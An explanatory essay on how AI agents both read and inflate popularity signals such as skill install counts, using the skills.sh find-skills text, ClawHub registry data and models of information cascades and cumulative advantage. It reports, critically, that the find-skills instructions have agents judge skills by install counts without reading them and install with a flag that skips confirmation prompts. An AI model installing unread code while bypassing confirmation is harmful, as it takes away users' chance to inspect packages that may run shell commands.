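# Feedback loops when AI agents both consume and generate popularity signals

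## How one agent's install becomes another agent's evidence

A popularity signal is a public number or rank that sums up earlier choices, such as a program's install count, a code repository's stars, a product's average rating or a paper's citation count. People have long used these signals as a shortcut, because if thousands of others picked something, presumably some of them looked at it first. AI agents, programs that use a language model and software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, now take the same shortcut. An agent that installs a package also raises its install count, and the next agent that needs that kind of package may sort its options by that count.

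Whether such a ranking still carries information about quality depends on how much the people or agents found out for themselves before choosing. The count alone can't show this, because a thousand careful comparisons and a thousand copies of one guess produce the same number.

### The skills.sh loop

An agent skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent installs to do a kind of task, such as reviewing code or writing release notes. Its core is a text file called SKILL.md. The web-hosting company Vercel announced a command-line tool for installing skills, along with a directory and leaderboard called skills.sh, in *Introducing skills, the open agent skills ecosystem*. The directory grew fast. *Agent Skills* (2026) reports a crawl that found 40,285 skills there by February 5, 2026, and the public dump behind *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) holds 133,149. *@skills*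 (2026) describes skills.sh as the dominant registry, meaning a public directory where agents or people find and install skills. Vercel prefers to call it a leaderboard because the files stay in their authors' GitHub repositories.

According to skills.sh's *Documentation*, the leaderboard ranks skills by telemetry, the usage data that the command-line tool sends to the server. When someone runs `npx skills add` followed by a skill's name, the tool sends an install event, and the server adds it to that skill's total. The skills with the largest totals rank highest. Vercel hides skills that its automated review finds suspicious and throttles counts that look inflated, but ratings and test results don't affect the order.

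One of the most widely installed skills in the directory is a skill for finding other skills. Vercel built it with agents in mind: Vercel's *Skills v1.1.1* presents find-skills, together with a mode that needs no keyboard input, as the route by which AI agents discover skills. The fullest recent copy of its text is in Claude Marketplaces' *Find Skills*, an entry in an independent directory, which gives August 21, 2026 as the date of the last update. An agent that follows the text goes through these steps:

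1. It works out the subject and the task, say "testing" and "write tests for a web app".
2. It looks at the skills.sh leaderboard before it searches for anything. The stated reason is that ranking by total installs brings up the "most popular and battle-tested options".
3. If the leaderboard has nothing suitable, it runs a keyword search.
4. It verifies quality. The rule for installs reads: "Prefer skills with 1K+ installs. Be cautious with anything under 100." The agent should also trust official publishers such as Anthropic and Microsoft over unknown ones, and be skeptical of a skill whose repository has fewer than 100 stars.
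5. It presents its find to the user with the install count and the install command. The sample reply in the text offers one number in support of the skill, "185K installs".
6. If the user wants to go ahead, the agent runs the install command with the flag `-y`, which, as the manual in Vercel Labs' *skills* explains, skips all confirmation prompts.

The tool then sends its event, the total goes up by one, and the next agent to reach step 2 has slightly more reason to choose the same skill.

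Step 4 is the weak point. It is called verification, but all three checks concern what others did or who the publisher is. The agent never has to open the skill's files or try the skill on the task. skills.sh encourages users to review a skill's SKILL.md before they install it, but the find-skills text has no such step.

A person still agrees to the install at step 6. The security company Mondoo, which scanned the skill on August 21, 2026, rated the `-y` instruction high severity because it removes the chance for a human to inspect the package. Mondoo's *find-skills* (2026) describes this as forced installation, which slightly overstates the problem, since the command comes only after the user has agreed. But the user has agreed to a recommendation based mainly on the install count, so their approval adds little information that was not already in the leaderboard.

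The thresholds are also sharp, so an agent that applies them is cautious about a skill with 90 installs and prefers one with 1,100, even if the two are equally good. This is awkward for a new skill, which needs recommendations to gain the installs that would get it recommended. An earlier copy of *find-skills* in another directory has the same cut-offs, so they were not a brief experiment.

The star check has a different fault, which is that stars belong to a repository, and a repository can hold many skills. Somebody copied find-skills into a much more famous repository, and the copy's page, skills.sh's *find-skills* (2026), shows 3,900 installs and 86,000 stars. Those stars are for the repository's other contents. Any skill its owners add to it meets the 100-star threshold immediately.

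Some of find-skills' own installs were made without comparing it to other skills. Claude Marketplaces shows 4.1 million installs for it, and Mondoo's scan shows 3.0 million. The release notes in *github vercel-labs/skills v1.2.1* include a fix to skip the "find-skills prompt" in certain modes, which implies that the command-line tool had been offering find-skills to people who came to install something else. A default offer like this can add installs without anyone having considered an alternative.

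### Who made the choice

If install events recorded who chose the skill, a reader could separate human choices from agent choices and discount one or the other, but the published descriptions contain no such field. skills.sh's *Privacy* lists the contents of an event as the skill's identifier, the name of an agent, a coarse time and a short fingerprint derived from the network connection. The agent named is most likely the program that will use the skill. The tool's field list on Mintlify, a documentation host, defines `agents` as "target agents", and the code excerpt in Perez's thread *How does the skill CLI implement telemetry?* fills the field from the list of programs that will receive the skill. A developer who types the command to equip Claude Code and a Claude Code agent that types it for itself send the same event.

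This could have changed since the field list was written. The October 6, 2026 entry in Releasebot's *skills Updates & Release Notes* (2026) includes a switch to new telemetry addresses but lists no new field.

It is technically easy to record whether a person or an agent typed an install command. GitHub has its own skill installer, and its published sample event has separate fields for `agent`, `agent_hosts` and whether a terminal was attached. Vercel distributes a small package that detects whether a command runs inside an AI agent, and Vercel's *detect agent* lists telemetry among the package's uses. But whoever typed the command may not have chosen the skill. A person may tell an agent to install a particular skill by name, or may type the install command for a skill that an agent recommended. A good record would also need to include where the skill's name came from.

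Skills.sh describes its install counts as coming from users who "opt in", but its *CLI Reference* states that the tool collects the data by default and that users can switch this off. The reference matches the other documentation, so the totals probably cover most ordinary installs, including those made by agents on developers' laptops. They exclude installs on automated build servers, where the tool turns telemetry off.

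When counting installs, skills.sh removes duplicates within an hour and then discards the fingerprint, so on that description a machine that installs the same skill again the next day adds to the total again. The rival registry ClawHub counts unique logged-in users, according to its *Telemetry*, so a person who runs ten agents adds one install per skill however often the agents reinstall it. ClawHub does not record who chose the skill either, but its rule at least keeps one machine's repeated installs from raising the count.

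An agent's install can probably influence another agent's choice within an hour or two, because duplicates are removed hourly and the leaderboard updates quickly. skills.sh's *API Reference* describes a version of the leaderboard that programs can read, with responses cached for 30 to 60 seconds. Its "hot" view compares installs in the last hour with installs in the same hour the day before. How often one agent's install influences another's choice is unknown, because the counts do not show which installs went through find-skills.

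### Other numbers that agents both write and read

Skill installs are the clearest example because the rule for reading install counts is written in plain text. Several older signals have the same structure, with different mixes of humans and agents producing and reading them. The speeds below are approximate.

| Signal | Who produces it | Who reads it | How fast the loop closes |
|---|---|---|---|
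| Skill installs | People and agents that run an install command | Agents with a skill such as find-skills; people browsing a leaderboard | An hour or two |
| Package downloads | Developers, coding agents, and build servers that fetch the same package again and again | Developers and coding agents that compare libraries | About a day, when the public counts refresh |
| GitHub stars | Account holders, and agents that act through their accounts | Agents that check a repository's standing; developers; researchers | Minutes |
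| Ratings and reviews | Mostly customers, and agents where a platform lets them post | Shopping agents, shoppers, and the platform's own ranking software | Days to weeks, since someone has to use the product first |
| Citations | Authors, increasingly with AI tools that find or suggest references | Literature-search agents, search engines and other authors | Months to years for papers; far less for reports that agents publish on the web |

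Popularity signals differ in how much judgement they reflect. A review takes some thought, and a star takes at least a deliberate click. An install or download is a by-product of doing the work, and an agent produces one whether or not the tool turns out to be good. Agents have little reason to star or review tools unless someone asks them to, so they probably add most to install and download counts, which reflect the least judgement.

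Researchers also use popularity counts to choose which skills to study. To find skills with real-world adoption, *From Anatomy to Smells* kept those with at least 10 weekly downloads, then took the top tenth by repository stars (at least 8,000). This reduced 133,149 skills to 5,410, and further steps produced a final sample of 238 files. The filter is a sensible way to exclude abandoned, low-quality skills, but it means that a study of how people write skills inherits any bias in the popularity counts.

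### How little human scrutiny lies behind the counts

A defender of popularity rankings could argue that agents are only relying on the judgement of people who tried the listed items first. The best measurement of how much of that judgement exists comes from ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared snapshots of the whole registry and found that it grew from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 in June, 91 days later. Nearly two thirds of the June listings dated from March and April.

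Human feedback did not keep up. In June, 77.86% of listings had no stars and no comments, roughly a fifth had stars but no comments, and only 1.72% had any comments. Listing pages showed the text of comments in March, but by the June snapshot ClawHub served only the number of comments. An agent that visits a page can therefore see how many comments a skill has received, but not whether they were favorable.

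Downloads, by contrast, are plentiful. Xiong and Zhang counted 62.3 million. The median listing had 515, while the top 10% of listings took 46.93% of the total and the top 1% took 21.36%. So the typical ClawHub skill has several hundred downloads and no visible sign that anyone formed an opinion of it. A skill without stars may still have users, since plenty of people use software for years without starring it. But downloads aren't necessarily installs, because crawlers and mirrors fetch files too. Xiong and Zhang treat downloads as a measure of reported attention, not active use, which seems right. An agent that sorts by downloads is therefore sorting by attention of unknown origin.

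This matters more because many of the skills mention privileged actions. Of the listings whose text the researchers could read, 85.06% matched at least one of their patterns for such actions, most often running shell commands or using the network. A match does not show that a skill is dangerous, but it is a good reason for somebody to read the skill before installing it.

Xiong and Zhang also tested whether a skill's popularity in June was associated with still being listed in July. Across the whole registry, skills with more downloads were somewhat more likely to remain. Among the 31,031 skills that already existed in March, they were less likely to remain. After adjustment for age, each standard deviation increase in downloads (on a log scale) was associated with about half the odds of staying listed (odds ratio 0.47). This doesn't prove that popular skills are worse, because staying listed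 is a poor measure of quality and 98.5% of the older skills stayed anyway. But the direction of the association depended on which skills were examined, which is a problem if agents use download counts as a fixed rule.

An agent also can't simply rely on the registry's automated security scans instead of the counts. The three scanners that ClawHub displays disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 listings that all three covered. In an audit, the most sensitive scanner caught 61.06% of the skills that human reviewers would have flagged, and the least sensitive caught 21.67%.

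### Two PDF tools

Suppose two skills, A and B, both extract tables from PDF files. B is better because it handles scanned pages, which A often doesn't. An agent must pick one of them to process a folder of invoices.

The agent can read both SKILL.md files and run both tools on one of the invoices. What it learns about an option by itself is its private signal. This signal is useful but noisy, because the invoice it tries may be a clean one on which A does fine. The agent can also look at the leaderboard, where A has 40,000 installs and B has 400. Those totals are the popularity signal.

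Suppose B does slightly better in the agent's own test, but the agent installs A because of the install counts. This is herding, which means following others' choices instead of making the choice one would have made alone. Herding can be reasonable. If each of those 40,000 installs followed a separate test, the total would be far better evidence than one test on a single invoice. A herding agent may also still take its own test into account. If A had crashed on the invoice, the agent might have chosen B.

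An information cascade is the more extreme state in which each new chooser ignores its private signal and copies, so that later choices add no information. It can begin after only two choices. Suppose each agent's test points to the better tool seven times in ten, and the agents choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices. The first agent's test favours A, so it installs A. The second agent also installs A, either because its test agrees or because its test favours B, which leaves the evidence tied, and a coin toss picks A. If the third agent's test favours B, that result cancels out the first agent's, but the second agent's choice still leans towards A, so the third agent reasonably installs A. Every later agent is in the same position. A's total can climb to 40,000 while reflecting the results of at most two tests. Even though every agent behaves sensibly, the worse tool takes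 both of the first two installs about one time in five (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195).

The same leaderboard could also arise without copying. Suppose all the agents run on the same language model, and its training data included many tutorials that use A. Each agent installs A because the model learned to favor it, and none of them looks at an install count. This is correlated choice: agreement that comes from shared models or training data and would occur even if no agent saw another's choice. The 40,000 installs are then closer to one independent opinion than to 40,000.

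Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the totals alone. They can test this by hiding the install counts, or shuffling them at random between A and B, and letting fresh agents choose. If the agents still pick A, the lead comes from correlated choice (or from A being good). If the lead disappears or follows the shuffled counts, the agents were herding. The difference matters to registry operators because hiding the counts would stop herding but not change a shared habit.

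Install counts and written recommendations can influence agents together, as in find-skills. Besides the rule about counts, its text names Vercel's and Anthropic's collections as top skills for web development. Every agent that loads the text reads those names and would lean towards them even if the leaderboard were down.

There are three competing views of where such loops lead. The first is that an option that gets ahead, perhaps by luck, keeps gaining because it is ahead, so popularity diverges from quality and the ranking ends up reflecting past rankings. The second is that agents will correct the rankings, because they can read code and run tests with far less effort than people can, and enough agents doing so will move B's total back towards what it would have been if agents had chosen independently. The third is that the counts have little effect, and that agents agree mainly because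 they share models and would converge on A even without a leaderboard.

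## The view that popularity runs away from quality

Two older theories support the claim that a ranking can drift away from quality even when everyone who uses it behaves sensibly. Economists developed the theory of information cascades to explain how a crowd can settle on a choice before most of its members have revealed what they know. The theory of cumulative advantage describes how an option that is already ahead gains more because it is ahead. Cascades depend on what people infer from earlier choices, while cumulative advantage requires only a tendency to pick whatever is on top.

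The calculations below about skills and agents are illustrative. Their inputs are round numbers, not measurements from a registry.

### Why two matching installs can be enough

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently introduced the idea of an informational cascade. In both models, people choose one after another. Each person has some private information and sees what earlier people chose, but not what they knew.

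The earlier example of the two PDF tools fits the version by Bikhchandani and colleagues. Each tool is equally likely at the start to be the better one, tests are right 70% of the time, and coin tosses settle ties.

Under Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds that A is better by how much more likely that observation would be if A were better than if B were. A test that favours A therefore multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The first agent has only its own test to go on, so anyone who sees it install A can infer the test result and multiply the odds by the same 7/3.

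The second agent's install is weaker evidence than the first, because it may have come from a coin toss. After seeing A installed, the second agent installs A whenever its own test favours A, and half the time when its test favours B. If A is better, it installs A with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.85. If B is better, it installs A with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × ½ = 0.65. So a second install of A multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.85/0.65, about 1.31.

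If the third agent's test favours B, the result multiplies the odds that A is better by 3/7, which cancels the evidence from the first install. The factor of 1.31 from the second install remains, so the third agent should still give A a 57% chance of being better. It therefore installs A whatever its test result, and later agents keep copying.

If B is the better tool, the first two agents both install it with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5%, which starts a correct cascade. In the 19.5% of cases mentioned earlier, they both install A, which starts a wrong one. In the remaining 21% of cases, they install different tools, their choices cancel out, and the third agent starts afresh. Since every fresh start has the same odds, the share of sequences that end in a wrong cascade is 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 24.7%. After ten agents, only about one sequence in 2,500 has not yet entered a cascade.

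An agent that ignored everybody else would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps the individual a little. But copying wastes nearly all of the group's information. Three agents that tested the tools independently and took a majority vote would be wrong 21.6% of the time, which is better than a cascade of any length. A majority of 101 independent agents would be wrong about once in 77,000 votes.

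A leaderboard that shows only totals is enough to produce this. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that an agent in their model doesn't need the full history, because the difference between the two counts gives it the same information.

### What the 24.7% depends on

The exact error rate depends on how agents break ties. If an agent with balanced evidence always followed its own test, a cascade would start only after two tests had actually agreed, and the wrong tool would win about 15.5% of the time. If it always followed the earlier install, the first agent would decide for everyone and the error rate would be 30%. Using the install count as a tie-breaker therefore gives the highest error rate of the three rules, though it sounds harmless.

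Banerjee's best-known example has this structure. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, and all initially believe there is a 51% chance that A is better. Ninety-nine of them then receive private signals favouring B, but the one person whose signal favours A happens to choose first. The second person's signal cancels out the first person's choice, so she follows her initial belief and goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her signal was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. The third person is therefore in the same position as the second, as is everyone after, and all one hundred end up at A.

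Banerjee uses the term "herd externality" for the harm the second person does to the rest by ignoring her own signal. Had she acted on it, the third person would have seen one choice for each restaurant and gone to B, and the others would have followed. He concludes that people who don't yet know their place in line may all agree to stop the first few from seeing what anyone else chose, a result that is relevant to any public ranking.

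Better testers don't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the first agent's test is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time. The second agent should defer to the first even when its own test disagrees, so every later agent copies the first and they are all wrong 29% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone from the third person onward would be better off if the first person were slightly less accurate than the others, because the second person would then act on her own signal. A registry where the most respected developers choose first could have this problem, even though each developer's choice would be good evidence on its own.

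Several other assumptions matter more than the tie rule. The agents see choices but never learn how those choices turned out, so a thousand failed invoices would not change the count. All tests are equally informative, and none is decisive. If a few agents had tests strong enough to outweigh the crowd, their contrary choices would be visible and could break the cascade. The 77,000 figure also assumes that the tests are independent, which may not be true for agents that run the same language model.

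### Why a rational cascade is fragile

The same reasoning that starts a cascade also makes it easy to break, which is the main weakness of this model as an explanation of lasting error. A rational agent knows that copied installs add no evidence about quality. Whether A has two installs or 40,000, the agent should put the probability that A is better at about 75% before it runs its own test. If it runs two independent tests and both favour B, it should switch to B.

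Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a public signal can also end a cascade that millions have joined, even if the signal is slightly weaker than one person's private signal. In a numerical example with private signals that are right 75% of the time, 81% of sequences are in the correct cascade by the thousandth person. That share rises to 86% with an average of one public test result per thousand people, and to 98% with ten. A few published comparisons of skills could therefore do more than another million installs to help a registry's users find the better ones.

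Once a cascade is running, any public evidence helps, because new installs no longer add information. But a poor-quality public signal that arrives before the cascade starts can do harm, because it may lead early agents to copy others and so hide what their own tests would have revealed.

### What people did in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). The experimenters chose one of two urns at random without revealing which. Each participant privately drew a ball that indicated the right urn two times in three, then publicly guessed the urn and earned money if the guess was correct. In most of the rounds where earlier guesses made copying the rational choice, participants formed a cascade, sometimes on the wrong urn. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and again observed substantial cascades.

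These results show that cascades occur among real people, but people also resist them. Eyster and Rabin (2010) cite Georg Weizsäcker's meta-study of 13 experimental datasets, which found that participants followed others far less than would have earned them the most money. They trusted their own draw too much, which reduces the number of cascades and unintentionally benefits later participants by giving them more real information.

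Copying was also easier to detect in the laboratory than it is on a leaderboard. Participants knew how accurate everybody's draw was and heard the guesses one at a time, so they could work out which guesses were probably copies. An agent that sees only a total, such as "40,000 installs", can't work out which installs were probably copies.

### Reading every install as a separate test

Eyster and Rabin studied what they call naive inference, in which a person realizes that earlier choosers had private information but forgets that those choosers were also watching each other. When a hundred people in a row go to restaurant A, a naive observer infers a hundred signals in favour of A, while a rational observer infers only two, given Eyster and Rabin's assumption that people follow their own signal when the evidence is balanced.

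In the simple choice between two tools, this mistake makes agents more confident without changing what they install. Naive agents enter cascades at the same moment as rational ones and are wrong equally often. Suppose A has 40,000 installs and B has none. The rational agent described above would switch after two contrary tests, while a naive agent would need 40,000 to consider the tools equally good. Naive cascades therefore lack the fragility that gave some hope in the rational model, because no ordinary benchmark or bad experience could outweigh that many installs.

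With richer choices, naive inference also produces errors that rational agents would avoid. Eyster and Rabin let each person see all earlier choices and choose any point on a scale from 0 to 1, so that every choice fully reveals how confident the person is. Private signals can be of any strength. Rational people in this setting always converge on the truth, but naive people may not, because they count early signals repeatedly. The third person counts the first signal twice, once from the first choice and once as part of the second. The fourth counts it four times. The tenth person gives the first signal 256 times the weight of the ninth, although both are equally informative.

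In the simulations, about 11% of naive sequences ended in complete confidence in the wrong answer. By the tenth person, 11% of naive choosers were at least 95% sure of the wrong answer, compared with 0.2% of rational ones. Eyster and Rabin also prove that people can become confident in the wrong answer even when the same three take turns forever and get new private information each turn. Any of them could have learned the truth by ignoring the other two. This is worrying for agents that do the same task every day, because more experience doesn't guarantee recovery if they keep treating each other's choices as new evidence.

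A bare total encourages naive inference because it omits the order of the installs, what each installer had seen, and whether any of them tested the tool. An agent would need this information to correct for redundancy. The simplest reading is to treat the total as 40,000 opinions, and the find-skills text encourages this by describing high-install skills as "battle-tested". Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) think it unrealistic to expect people to discount redundancy fully even when they watch their neighbours choose. It is harder still to do so with an anonymous total.

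Eyster and Rabin say that their model is an extreme case and will not fit any dataset closely, but it has some support. They report that Dorothea Kübler and Weizsäcker classified participants in one experiment by their style of reasoning and found more who resembled naive observers than any other type. The two researchers also found that longer cascades were more stable. Under rational inference, length shouldn't matter, because the extra choices are uninformative.

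This is compatible with the finding that participants follow others too little, because a person can give too little weight to other people overall and still give far too much of that weight to whoever went first.

### When being ahead is itself an advantage

On real skill registry leaderboards, small skills keep gaining users alongside popular ones. Strict cascade models don't account for this, because in them the losing tool never gets another install once agents start to copy. In practice, only some choosers follow the crowd, and the crowd's influence varies with the size of the lead. Theories of cumulative advantage describe this more gradual process.

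In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, Merton (1968) described how eminent scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, and how this concentrates resources and talent. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price turned the idea into a mathematical model of citations. In his model, a paper's chance of being cited next is proportional to the number of citations it already has plus a small constant, which allows a new paper to get its first citation.

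The economist Brian Arthur applied similar reasoning to technology. He circulated his model as *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two kinds of adopters arrive in random order. One kind naturally prefers technology A and the other prefers B, but each technology becomes more valuable to everyone as more people adopt it.

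Suppose that fans of B value it 10 points more than A, and that each additional adopter adds half a point to a technology's value. While the counts are close, everyone follows their own taste, and A's lead goes up and down like the winnings in a coin-tossing game. Once A leads by more than 20, even fans of B are better off with A, so every later arrival chooses A and the lead keeps growing. B has a similar threshold, and if people keep arriving for long enough, one of the two is certain to be reached. Which one depends on the order of arrival, so the same people and technologies could have produced the opposite result, much as parallel groups of listeners produced different hits in the Music Lab experiment.

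The minority's favourite wins more often when people give up their own preference sooner, because the counts have had less time to reflect what the majority prefers. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a short mathematical guide, gives a formula for when one kind of adopter is more common. If 60% of arrivals prefer technology B to technology A, and everyone switches as soon as the other technology leads by 3, A still takes the market about 23% of the time. If they switch only at a lead of 10, this falls to 1.7%.

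Arthur's historical example is the car engine. He suggests that gasoline gained its decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline designs were temporarily better, and that steam might have been preferable with the same development. He admits that such engineering claims need caution, and it is hard to know how good a technology would have become with more development.

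The result also requires increasing returns. With constant returns, where popularity adds nothing to value, Arthur's two technologies split the market evenly in the long run and the effects of historical accidents average out. The same can happen if the benefits of popularity eventually level off.

The comparison with agent skills is imperfect. Arthur's late adopters choose the popular technology because it has become better for them. A skill is mostly a text file, which doesn't improve when another agent installs it, although a popular skill may attract more bug reports and better maintenance. A skill leaderboard can lock in only if agents favour popular skills more than those benefits justify.

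### How slowly independent choices correct a proportional ranking

A simple model separates how strongly agents follow popularity from how many ignore it. The independent share, a, is the fraction of choices made without regard to popularity. The remaining choices follow popularity with steepness γ, which measures how sharply an option's chance of being chosen rises with its count. With γ = 1, the chance is proportional to the count, so a tool with twice the installs is twice as likely to be chosen next. With γ = 2, it is four times as likely.

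Take γ = 1 first. Let n be the total number of installs, x the share that B has now, and q the share that B would have if every agent chose independently. The next install goes to B with probability

aq + (1 − a)x.

One more install moves B's share by a(q − x)/(n + 1) on average. Each install therefore shrinks the average gap between q and x by a fraction a/(n + 1), and these reductions compound, so the average gap falls in proportion to n^(−a).

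The gap tends to zero for any a above zero. This is self-correction, the movement of popularity back towards the ranking that independent choices would give, and it means that proportional copying alone doesn't cause permanent runaway. If a is exactly zero, nothing pulls the share back, and two tools that start with one install each are equally likely to end up with any split.

But the correction can be very slow, because each new install is a smaller fraction of the total than the last, and only some installs help close the gap. When a = 0.1, only one in ten does, and the total must grow by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000, to halve the gap.

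In the PDF tools example, A has 40,000 installs and B has 400. If 80% of independent choosers would pick B and the independent share, a, is one tenth, B overtakes A on average only when the total reaches about 650 million installs. If the independent share is one half, B overtakes A at about 280,000. Whether B overtakes A before the tools are obsolete therefore depends almost entirely on a.

The calculation assumes that installs stay in the count forever, as in an all-time total, that the two tools never change, and that a stays constant. Correction would be faster if agents became more independent when they noticed that a popular tool was failing, and slower if they became less independent as the leader's count grew.

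### When popularity counts for more than its share

When γ is above 1, the outcome itself can change. Suppose γ = 2 and the two tools are equally good, so that independent agents split evenly. If A happens to have 51% of installs, agents that follow popularity choose it about 52% of the time, because 51² is about 52% of 51² + 49². Among these agents, A's margin over an even split doubles from one percentage point to about two.

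The followers make up only 1 − a of all agents, so the chance that the next install goes to A is about 2(1 − a) percentage points above one half. The lead grows if this is more than one point, because new installs then favour A more strongly than the existing total does, and shrinks if it is less. When a is below ½, the even split is unstable, and the tools settle at shares of ½(1 ± √(1 − 2a)). Chance determines which tool gets the larger share. When a is ½ or above, an even split is the only possible outcome.

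| Independent share a | γ = 1: growth in total installs needed to halve the gap | γ = 2: where two equally good tools settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1,000,000 times | 97% and 3% |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | 95% and 5% |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 85% and 15% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 50% and 50% |

For other values of γ above 1, the even split becomes unstable when a is below 1 − 1/γ. At γ = 3, for example, two thirds of agents would have to ignore popularity to keep the even split stable.

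A lopsided split between equally good tools is unfair to the less popular one's developers, but it doesn't harm users. There is more reason for concern when the tools differ in quality. If γ = 2 and a = 0.1 as before, and 80% of independent agents again prefer B, B's share of installs can settle at about 98% or about 9%. It reaches 98% if it starts above roughly 46%, and otherwise is likely to get stuck at 9%. More installs don't help B once it is stuck, since they reproduce the same split.

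This trap disappears once a exceeds about 22.5%, because B's advantage among independent agents is then enough for B to escape. The threshold of one half applies only when the tools are equal, which is when the ranking matters least, and a clear difference in quality lowers it considerably.

In the extreme case, agents that sort by installs always take the top result. B then gets installs only from agents that choose independently and prefer it, a fraction aq of the total, and it can overtake A only if that fraction is more than half of new installs. With q = 0.8, more than 62.5% of agents would have to choose independently. If only 5% do, then of 40,000 installs made while A is on top, 38,400 go to A and 1,600 go to B. Of those 40,000 installs, 2,000 were independent, and they favoured B by four to one. The registry therefore contains plenty of evidence about which tool is better, but its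 totals favour A because they combine the independent installs with the copied ones.

### A threshold of 1,000 installs

The find-skills rule tells agents to prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs. A new skill below that threshold gets almost no installs from agents that follow the rule, even if it is close to 1,000. The rule therefore acts as a cutoff, unlike sorting skills by installs or favoring them in proportion to their installs.

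Suppose agents make 100 choices a day between an established skill and a better newcomer. In 95 of those choices, the agent applies the threshold and installs the established skill. In the other five, the agent ignores install counts and picks the newcomer 80% of the time, so the newcomer gains four installs a day and needs 250 days to reach 1,000 installs. For comparison, the number of listings on ClawHub nearly doubled in 91 days.

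The newcomer's growth then depends on how agents choose among qualifying skills. If they compare them on merit and 80% choose the newcomer, it gains 80 installs a day and its rival gains 20. Suppose the established skill had only just qualified when the newcomer appeared. It has 25,000 installs by day 250, and the newcomer catches up 400 days later. If agents instead pick the qualifying skill with the most installs, the newcomer still gains only four a day.

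The delay also varies greatly with traffic. In a busy category with 1,000 choices a day, the newcomer qualifies in 25 days. In a specialist category with five choices a day, it needs 5,000 days, or almost 14 years. Competition among newcomers lengthens the delay further. If ten equally good newcomers split the independent choices in the original example, each waits 2,500 days. A fixed threshold therefore causes the longest delays for specialized skills, for which a general leaderboard is also least informative.

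The rule is less strict than the example implies, because it is only a preference and agents can still recommend a smaller skill. Authors can also bring in users through their own websites or social media. With a starting rate of four installs a day, even a few more would noticeably shorten the wait.

Still, the assumption that only 5% of agents consider anything besides the count has the largest effect. If every agent tried both skills on its own task before installing one, the newer skill would gain 80 installs a day from the start and pass the threshold in 13 days.

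## The view that agents will correct the rankings

Cascades depend on choosers having little information of their own. Two earlier installs can outweigh a chooser's own test if it is right 70% of the time, but not if it is much more accurate. Optimists argue that agents will have these more accurate tests. A developer who needs a PDF tool in a hurry may glance at the top three results and pick one. An agent can read the source code of all three, run their test suites and try each on the user's own invoices, then do the same for seven more tools with little extra effort.

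Suppose, as before, that a test on one invoice identifies the better tool 70% of the time. An agent that tests eleven invoices and goes with the majority is right 92% of the time. In a wrong cascade on tool A, a rational agent starts out about 75% confident in A and switches to B only if B does better on at least seven of the eleven invoices. If B is the better tool, this happens 79% of the time, so a single thorough agent will usually switch. These figures treat the invoices as independent, which overstates the agent's accuracy if they all come from the same supplier.

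### Evidence that no crowd can outweigh

Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that whether a wrong cascade can last depends on the strongest private signal anyone might receive, which can be far stronger than the typical one. Signals are bounded if there is a limit to how sure they can make anybody. One invoice can multiply the odds by at most 7/3, and eleven invoices that all agree multiply them by about 11,000, so both kinds of test are bounded. Signals are unbounded if, for any level of strength, there is some chance that a chooser's private evidence will exceed it, in favour of either option. A rational crowd is certain to settle on the better option eventually if signals are unbounded, but it may settle on the worse one forever if they are bounded.

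*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of this literature, gives the reasoning. Suppose public opinion settled at 99% in favour of A. Some agents would still find evidence for B stronger than 99 to 1 and install B. This would happen more often if B really were better, so every install, even of A, would carry a little information. An endless run of installs would therefore move opinion away from 99%, so it can't have settled there. For the same reason, opinion can't settle at any other level short of certainty.

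In this model, an agent that installs B when opinion stands at 99% for A must have strong evidence, so anyone who sees the install and reasons correctly should now lean towards B. On a leaderboard, the same install only raises B's count from 400 to 401, so this kind of correction works poorly for agents that see only totals.

Decisive evidence about a tool would be a finding that settles the matter whatever the crowd thinks, such as code that secretly uploads the user's files or a reproducible case in which A drops every second row of a table. Agents can find such things by reading and running code, so the optimists' case is stronger for software than for restaurants. It is harder to show decisively that a tool is good, because a clean test run covers only the cases that somebody thought to include. But when the choice is between two tools, a fatal flaw in one is strong evidence for the other.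 The choice is difficult when both tools work and B is only somewhat better at scanned pages, because no single finding settles it and an agent can only keep testing them on more invoices.

The distinction between bounded and unbounded evidence matters less in practice than in the theorem. A cascade can start only when public opinion is stronger than any private evidence an agent could have. If every agent ran eleven invoices and reasoned correctly, the probability of a wrong cascade would therefore be below 1 in 11,000, compared with 24.7% when each agent runs one. The survey makes the related point that no data could distinguish extremely rare decisive signals from signals that are never decisive.

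The slowness of correction is a more serious problem. *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* (2017) shows that if private signals follow a bell curve, so that very strong ones are very rare, the expected time until the crowd stops making mistakes is infinite. The crowd does eventually stop, but a small chance of extremely long delays dominates the average. If a registry's tools become obsolete within a few years, its rankings may never be corrected.

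Agents may also want different things from a tool. Smith and Sørensen found that when preferences differ, learning can stall without a cascade. Suppose some agents mostly handle scans and others very long files. Installs could keep splitting 60 to 40 between A and B under either of two explanations of what the tools are good at. More installs would then not show which explanation is right, even though every agent was still using its own test.

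### Language models in a herding experiment

Two Federal Reserve economists have tested whether agents follow their private signals. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a well-known herding experiment with language models in place of people. Cipriani and Guarino ran the original with 32 finance professionals in London, in four groups of eight.

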